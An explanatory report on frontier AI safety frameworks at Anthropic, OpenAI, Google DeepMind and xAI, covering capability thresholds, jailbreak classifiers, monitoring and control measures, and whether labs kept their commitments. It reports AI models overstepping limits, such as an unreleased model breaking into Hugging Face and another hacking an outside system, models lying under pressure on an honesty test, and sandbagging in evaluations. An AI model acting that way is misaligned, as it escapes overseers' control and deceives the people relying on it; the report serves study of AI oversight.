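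Standards bodies could in turn copy the labs' use of triggers. Microsoft, for example, first checks a model for early signs of a dangerous ability and assesses it more deeply only if it finds them. The Defense Department might have reviewed its systems more carefully if a quick check had identified the ones that needed attention. Meta's framework ties its risk thresholds to three outcomes: stopping development, not releasing the model, or releasing it. General standards allow a much wider range of responses, including doing nothing further. Labs can also revise their documents whenever they like, whereas ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is slow given how quickly AI changes.

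Ziosi and colleagues expect a combination of the two approaches to work better than either alone. But they only compared documents, so they can't show that either approach has changed what engineers do. They point to the standards' decades of use in high-risk industries, but regulators deserve some of the credit for the results in aviation and medical devices, because they can keep an unsafe product off the market. Many of the recommendations would also add definitions, justifications and records to a lab's framework. A lab that adopted all of them without giving its testers more time or authority could end up with a document much more like TOGAF.

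## How does a frontier safety framework reach engineers?

A frontier safety framework reaches engineers when a worry about, for example, biological weapons becomes a test they have to run and a safeguard they have to build before a release. The best-documented case is the protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The framework probably caused most of the work against misuse. It explains less of the security work, because a company with such valuable secrets has other reasons to guard them.

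### From a threat to a test

The process starts with experts on how an attack would work. For biological weapons, Anthropic's staff consulted specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and other organisations, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The consultations suggested that AI would mostly help attackers through long projects and repeated questions. Engineers therefore had to stop anyone from getting reliable help week after week, but didn't have to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. A description like this of who might attack, and how, is a threat model, and it shapes what engineers build.

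The next step is to set a capability threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the thresholds, and the board approves them. A model crosses the lower of the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has two levels for each danger, High and Critical. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

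Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk.

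Some thresholds are hard to turn into a test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). No engineer can run a test for that, so staff have to estimate the trend and judge how much of it AI caused. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

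To test for weapons thresholds, evaluation engineers give the model tasks that stand in for parts of the real work, such as acquiring a virus, and outside experts try to get dangerous help from it. Engineers also have to get the model's best performance, for example by letting it reason step by step or make several attempts, because a model that underperforms in testing looks safer than it is. METR lists this requirement among the common elements of labs' policies. The results are scores, transcripts and the experts' written impressions.

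The testing schedule affects how engineers spend their time. Anthropic's first policy called for a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. This is decent evidence that the rule governed people's work, since the company would have had little reason to relax a schedule that teams ignored.

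Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that a model used only by staff poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it publishes such an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI tests models during development and before deployment. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold.

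### From a test result to a release

Somebody then has to explain what the results mean. At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report, which covers the threats, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues look for gaps in the reasoning before the report goes to executives. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents that staff write, a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how the protections work and how effective they are. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before the release of a model that has reached a relevant capability level. It also calls for one before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

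A careful report can still have no bearing on a release decision. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work from inside the company, and had an internal team and METR review it. Anthropic finalised the report in late October 2025, five months after releasing the model. The report was useful practice, but no release depended on it. Anthropic described it as not "load-bearing", because the model had not crossed the threshold that would have required such a report.

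Engineers also need to know which safeguards are enough. Anthropic's earlier policies defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required controls. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the policy has instead recommended that developers of future models make a strong argument that the risk is low, because Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid. Engineers can now choose a better safeguard that nobody had thought of when the policy was written. But it is harder for them to tell when they have done enough, and a manager in a hurry has more room to say that they have.

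The last step is approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews both reports and recommends whether to deploy. Company leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate.

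Insiders make the decision at all three companies, and at Anthropic and OpenAI they include executives who are also responsible for revenue. Anthropic has promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this review will not assess whether the decisions were good.

Anthropic's procedure is also not tied entirely to individual releases, because the company does not write a new Risk Report for each model. It publishes a system card with the launch, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments using the company's risk assessments. An engineer releasing a model in March may therefore be relying partly on an analysis from January.

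OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The old thresholds were still in use in September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. It is less clear who now does the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Critics also dispute whether labs have always followed their published steps.

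### The ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's ASL-3 rules had two parts. One required safeguards that would withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other required strong protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

In early 2025 Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged it far enough below the weapons threshold. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next model, its most advanced, even if it had not established that they were necessary. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested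 before.

Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and called the protections precautionary. But *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required the higher standard unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. People who wanted weaker safeguards therefore had to show that the model qualified for them. Without that rule, a team with ambiguous results could have released the model as planned and kept testing.

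Engineers working on misuse concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. Their main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. To train them, engineers sorted possible requests into prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless categories, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

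Slower, more accurate monitors checked conversations afterwards. Anthropic paid outside researchers to find jailbreaks, first against the classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then against Opus 4. These researchers and other testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and engineers identified fixes. Anthropic planned to respond to each new jailbreak by generating many variations of it and retraining a classifier on them within days or weeks.

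Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Many are common at security-conscious companies, such as letting only approved software run on work computers. A more unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. If the weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second but would need about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second, which would give the security team far longer to notice. The limits Anthropic introduced in 2025 were preliminary, and the company expected to tighten them.

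### What the protections cost

Classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, such as a vaccine researcher's question about a virus. Anthropic lets some organisations apply for exemptions, but they must show that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage rules. The company expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of traffic and called the extra computation "moderate", but its activation report gives no figure for either.

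Some work became less convenient for staff. To access the model weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Some code changes need additional reviews. Anthropic reports that the code controls did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps review routine changes.

Anthropic also had to pay for security staff. It expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security under ASL-3, and reported 5.2 per cent. In a company of 1,000, that would be 52 people who could otherwise have worked on products.

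### Would Anthropic have built them anyway?

The timing supports the view that the framework shaped what engineers built. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for ASL-3 with four layers of defence against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and a rapid response to jailbreaks. Engineers had built all four by the activation in May 2025. Because the policy and the plan came first, Anthropic can't have written them to describe work already done for other reasons.

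The policy also gave people outside the safety team a reason to help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. A product manager who wanted to launch Opus 4 on schedule therefore needed the classifiers to be ready. Responsible AI staff at other companies have typically had to persuade product managers that a fix was worth a delay.

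Anthropic makes a similar claim. It calls the policy a "forcing function" that makes departments coordinate on work they would otherwise put off, and gives ASL-3 as an example. The company has an interest in believing that its policy works, but its account fits the sequence of events.

Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic launched alongside Opus 4, offers a rough comparison. It had made smaller gains on the weapons tests, and Anthropic released it under the older, weaker protections. So the company added classifiers where its tests suggested that the threshold might be close, rather than adding them to every model to look responsible. However, a sensible lab without a framework might also have given stronger protections only to its most dangerous model.

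The 5.2 per cent figure is also suggestive, because when an organisation ends up just above a minimum, the minimum has often influenced the result. But Anthropic counted "security-adjacent" roles, and a company can raise such a figure by reclassifying a few people without hiring anyone.

The case is weaker for security. In July 2023, two months before its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic published a discussion of requiring two people to approve access to model weights. In its October 2024 plan, it said that many of the listed security measures were already in place. Stolen weights would also hurt the company commercially, and business customers often ask suppliers for evidence of good security. The framework may have sped this work up or made it more complete, but Anthropic would have had reasons to do much of it anyway. In the same month as the activation, Anthropic also narrowed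 the security standard to exclude employees who had access to the weights or could request it.

The misuse classifiers are a better sign of the framework's influence. They use computing power, irritate some paying users, and mostly protect people who are not customers, so the reason to build them is mostly public safety. Anthropic's staff might have built them without a policy, but the policy plausibly determined when, because it required them before a launch the company wanted.

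### OpenAI's reviews before staff use

OpenAI now also checks models before its own staff use them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model enters each of the last two stages. The first review matters because a coding assistant with access to a lab's internal systems could damage them, or tamper with the training of its successor, months before launch.

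OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves. The company treated full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as a future goal.

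A safety case requires different work from engineers than a checklist does. Suppose a team wants staff to start using a new coding model and argues that monitoring will catch any attempt at sabotage. On a checklist, the team could tick "monitoring in place", but for a safety case the engineers would have to show that the monitor covers everything the model does, that it catches sabotage planted as a test, and that somebody responds to its alerts. If the monitor covers only three of the model's five tools, the argument fails, even if every test on those three went well.

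OpenAI also has a central system that can halt a job, stopping the model's output within 35 seconds of the order. The central control matters more than the speed, because staff no longer have to persuade whichever team is running the job. The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. The monitoring that OpenAI described in August aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web. If a manager then took an hour to decide, the halt would account for less than 1 per cent of the delay. The system's usefulness therefore depends on whether the people in charge are willing to stop an expensive job on incomplete evidence.

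OpenAI's engineers probably needed an outside shock to adopt all these procedures in 2026, and the company's existing Preparedness Framework was not the obvious cause. Earlier that year, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The breach and the training pauses OpenAI ordered later in the year gave managers strong reasons to tighten the rules, whatever the framework required.

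The November procedures may matter more once the memory of the breach fades and a new manager wants to skip a review. So far they are mostly evidence of what OpenAI requires. A record of a model failing a review and going back to research, including the reasons, would be much better evidence that the reviews affect decisions.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company's policy has required since February 2026, sets engineering goals with target dates that apply regardless of test results. A capability threshold, by contrast, creates work when a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic publishes a partly redacted version of the Roadmap, gives all full-time employees the full text, and logs each goal it meets, changes or drops. The goals are not firm commitments. The pressure to meet them comes mainly from the embarrassment of missing a public deadline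 and from colleagues who can see what a team promised.

One goal concerned red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic said it aimed to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders for jailbreaks and has had hundreds of participants. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the deadline.

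Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that engineers built an automated system and compared it with bounties run between April and September. They compared the two on eight questions about biological weapons for each of three generations of classifiers, making 24 contests. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

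This strong result puts the goal clearly at the "performed" level. Anthropic chose, ran and graded the test, and eight questions are a small sample of what an attacker might ask. But the company had written down the standard of comparison in February, which made it harder to claim success against an easier one in October.

The engineers would probably have built the system anyway, perhaps later. When Anthropic set the goal, it already had in mind a technical approach that it expected to work. A fast automated attacker is useful to any team that maintains classifiers, and AI models improved so much during 2026 that the task may have become easier. The early finish could be due to that progress as much as to the deadline.

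Other goals give better evidence on this question, partly because they went less well. Anthropic had promised to check its training data systematically against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. Engineers ran the check on a representative sample and found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so they stopped running it routinely. In October the company retired the whole goal, which also included tests of its alignment methods. It had run those tests less extensively than it intended. The team probably would not have introduced the data check at that time without the goal, so the Roadmap seems to have caused some extra work.

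By Anthropic's own account, however, the engineering work that followed its data retention goal didn't need the Roadmap. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. The company promised an internal report on the problem by 1 April and finished it on 29 March. It then started a major project to change its practices for some future models, but decided against a new public goal because "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure.

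In May, Anthropic also postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements, which it thought would reduce risk more. Engineers then built prototypes of isolated computing environments but did little work on the physical security to go with them. Another project produced a working prototype for verifying that outputs come from the right model weights, and met its September deadline. During that project, engineers also added digital signatures to all internal traffic carrying model outputs, which revealed one rare, harmless fault.

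The changes may well have been sensible. A public log shows readers that a deadline moved and what reason the company gave, which is more than most responsible AI programmes have offered. Readers still can't tell from it whether an engineer was overruled or how the company would otherwise have spent the time.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique on LessWrong, counts maintaining the Roadmap among the new policy's most important soft commitments, though it finds the Roadmap mostly very high level, with some good details. Its author is more doubtful about the policy's list of thresholds and planned safeguards, which seems unlikely to constrain a company that generally cares about the safety of its models. Goals with deadlines can still influence such a company, because people may put off a task they care about when a launch is approaching. The Roadmap would face a harder test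 if a goal slowed down a product that Anthropic wanted to sell, and none of the goals completed by October 2026 clearly did.

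## Have AI labs followed their own frameworks?

Labs have sometimes followed their frameworks even when doing so took extra time and money. But at least once, a lab released a model that exceeded the lab's own published limit. For most releases, there is too little public evidence to tell whether the lab followed its framework. This is partly because some rules are worded so loosely that a lab can hardly break them, such as a promise to "consider" something. So whether a lab kept its commitments doesn't show how much its framework required.

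### How much the texts commit labs to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses only the wording of the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit research group, scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed deadly risks for decades. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

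Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI's at 33. Google DeepMind's scored 20 and xAI's 16. The median was 18, and Cohere's framework came last with 8. A framework that combined the best of the 12 companies' clauses on each criterion would score 54, so labs could promise much more without inventing anything new. But some of the best clauses came from companies with less advanced models, and Stelling and colleagues point out that these companies may face less pressure to act on what they write.

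Ten of the 12 companies got at least half marks for describing who decides whether a model may go ahead and on what basis, but none reached 25 per cent for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Most also kept their discretion over pausing. If one lab promises to withhold any model that scores above 60 on a hazard test, and another promises to consider withholding it "as appropriate", only the first breaks its promise by releasing a model that scores 75, although both labs would be taking the same risk.

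A lab can score low without being careless, because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and a lab may do more in private than it promises in public. The scores also don't measure whether labs keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. They also checked whether a process exists, not whether it is any good, so a company could score well by clearly defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything.

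The scores have other limits. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague sentence deserves 25 or 50 per cent, although the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 per cent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

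It is easy to verify whether a company has published its framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish theirs. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires such a model to have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and are separate from the safeguards against misuse by customers.

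OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its monitoring did not meet that standard. It monitored its staff's use of the model asynchronously, so it could detect a harmful action but not block it. OpenAI accepted that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework.

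OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said that the model had not shown this ability on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

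The critics have the better argument about the wording. The framework lists its rules in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where it introduces one of the dangers of a High model, but the safeguards column contains no such condition. A second table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the line in the first table would add little to that requirement.

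OpenAI's reading is still somewhat reasonable, because the safeguards presumably exist to address the risk in the neighbouring column, which involves autonomy. But if the company knew what it meant, it could have corrected the text before the release. Instead, it explained its intended meaning in the system card and promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

A bigger weakness in OpenAI's defence is that it handled uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule this out. On autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust test, yet it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the other safeguards off. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the dispute over the wording would not have mattered.

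OpenAI also reported that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks even after tens of hours of work. This falls short of the framework's definition of autonomy, which involves carrying out a serious attack alone, but it should have made OpenAI less confident that the model lacked that ability.

OpenAI did much more about misuse. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the system that screens requests and answers for dangerous material. They found six universal jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI promised to fix the testers' jailbreaks but decided they were no reason to delay the release, since it had other layers of defence. It is not clear what result would have stopped the launch.

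A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the dispute is also a legal one. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

The argument returned after the Hugging Face breach in July, in which two OpenAI models reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), the Midas Project's founder argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The breach showed that the danger behind the rule was real, but not that OpenAI broke the rule in February, because the models involved were newer and more capable. It is also unclear whether a test run counts as "large-scale internal deployment".

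### Google's Deep Think update

The dispute over Google is about what a lab must do when it improves a model it has already tested. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for harder reasoning. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher quotes Google's commitment in its Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new risk evaluations.

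A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also done additional safety evaluations, which supported the decision to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, users had an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor.

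The inference that Google had changed the underlying model is plausible but unproven, because letting a model reason for longer can also raise its puzzle scores a great deal. Google's first answer is weak either way. The rule as quoted depends on how much performance improves, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase.

Google's second answer is stronger. If staff did the additional evaluations before the launch, Google probably followed the rule, which calls for evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind only 25 per cent for public disclosure, noting that its framework doesn't commit it to publishing system cards. Google may therefore have kept its promise without anyone outside being able to check. To be sure, we would need to know when staff ran the additional evaluations and on which model.

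### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule is the easiest to check because it contains a number. MASK is a test that puts a model under pressure to lie, then compares its answers with what it states when there is no pressure. By Gallagher's account, xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on this test. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a score of 71.9 per cent.

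xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. There is something to be said for this, since most of a coding assistant's work looks nothing like the conversations in an honesty test. But a coding assistant can also change files and run commands, and a programmer needs an honest answer when asking whether it has deleted anything. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater in this kind of work.

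xAI's exemption is harder to defend on its timing than on its merits. Staff were presumably already preparing the coding model when the company published the limit, so xAI could have written an exemption for coding models into the framework. A limit doesn't constrain a company that announces exemptions only after a model has failed. Unless the framework contained an exemption that Gallagher left out, this is the clearest breach of the three.

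The limit was also very lenient. A model that lied in 49 of every 100 pressured conversations would have passed, and xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking passed at about that rate. Gallagher calls its 49 per cent an honesty rate, but it must be a dishonesty rate, because Gallagher places it just below the threshold. xAI may have improved the model until it passed, or the score may have been a coincidence. Either way, the release met the limit without giving users much assurance of honesty.

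The Midas Project runs a public tracker of companies' changes to their safety policies and violations of them, and Gallagher describes a consistent pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a launch. Because the project looks for violations and has not published a comparable count of releases that followed the rules, its cases can't be used to estimate how often labs break their rules. They are more useful for showing how a rule fails. OpenAI disputed what its rule meant, Google disputed whether an update needed new tests, and xAI disputed which models its limit covered.

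### OpenAI's response to Astra

The best-documented case of adherence in 2026 also involves OpenAI. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

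On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI took these steps before it confirmed, on 1 September, that Astra had crossed the threshold.

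OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days after the first announcement. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety before.

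Whether this satisfied the rule depends on how strictly we read it. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, so OpenAI did not halt all development. But the rule requires a halt only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced its controls along with its finding. If those controls met a Critical standard, OpenAI could have resumed work as soon as it had written them down. It went further and kept workloads paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. However, the framework doesn't define a Critical standard in advance, so OpenAI was judging its own controls by a standard it had only just set.

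The Hugging Face breach makes it harder to credit the framework with these decisions. Immediately after the breach, before it had any finding about Astra, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and it did not need a threshold to do so. The company cited both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for the later slowdown. According to Fortune, it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though companies have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation.

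A comparison of two requirements within OpenAI is more informative. After the breach, the company required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. After judging that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The breach can explain the original requirement, but the extension followed from the judgment about Astra. A careful lab might have done the same without a framework, since Astra was more capable than Sol, but OpenAI gave that judgment as its reason.

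OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company that only wanted to look careful could have done so with less computing power.

OpenAI had been less forthcoming in July about the models that hacked Hugging Face. Several safety experts told Nolan that these models also appeared to be Critical, which would have required a halt. OpenAI did not say whether they were, and pointed to a review it was conducting with outside advisers. In August it said that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

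The wording allows either view. The Midas Project's founder thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but conceded that they might not have exploited flaws of "all severity levels". The alternative test requires that Hugging Face was a hardened target and that the attack was of a new kind. The experts could not determine either because they lacked the necessary records, which OpenAI had.

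### Shortfalls that labs reported themselves

Labs have also published some of the evidence against them. The strongest evidence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, that the monitoring was not up to standard, came from OpenAI's own system card. In August, OpenAI added that it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it had thought were the riskiest work. It said the monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. The Next Web reported that this gap included the model that escaped in July. Anthropic's public log of its Roadmap also lists goals that it postponed or dropped.

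These admissions are credible because they embarrass the companies that made them. They are also selective, since each lab decides what to admit and how to describe it. OpenAI presented the February shortfall as consistent with a proper reading of its framework, and the August one as a past judgement about where the risk lay. It did not say that it had broken a rule in either case.

When a lab discloses an incident, readers also can't tell whether it followed its framework unless it explains which rules applied. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system. A testing company had misconfigured its setup and given the model internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta could have followed every step of its framework and still had this accident,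 or it could have skipped a required check on the testing company.

### The promises to the White House

Cases like these are weak evidence of how companies usually behave, so some researchers have scored many companies on the same list of commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. The list is shorter than a frontier safety framework, but many of the companies with frameworks also made these commitments.

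In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched for public documents from each company up to the end of 2024 and gave a point if the documents showed the company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every question separately. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest.

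OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13. The average was a little over 50 per cent. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. The commitment to empower trust and safety teams is one of the most relevant to everyday engineering, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had given those teams enough resources or authority.

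The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent. Only the lower one is possible, because the other five companies could each earn at most two of the three points, which caps the average at just under 21 per cent. A zero may not mean poor security, since a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it.

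Some points were too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

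The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for those that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of that group's high score reflects work it would have done without signing.

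### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in up to six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. They chose how to weight the 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

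Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, two Chinese companies got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's average was 2.66 on a scale where 2.7 earns a B-, so one slightly more generous expert could have raised its grade.

Most of the grade has little to do with whether a company follows its framework. Four of the 37 indicators concern the frameworks, and those four assess the published text. The area closest to practice is risk assessment, where the experts looked at tests that companies had carried out and gave the top three labs a C+ each. A company could follow its own framework perfectly and still lose marks on other indicators, such as whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

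| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Overall safety grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Not scored | F |
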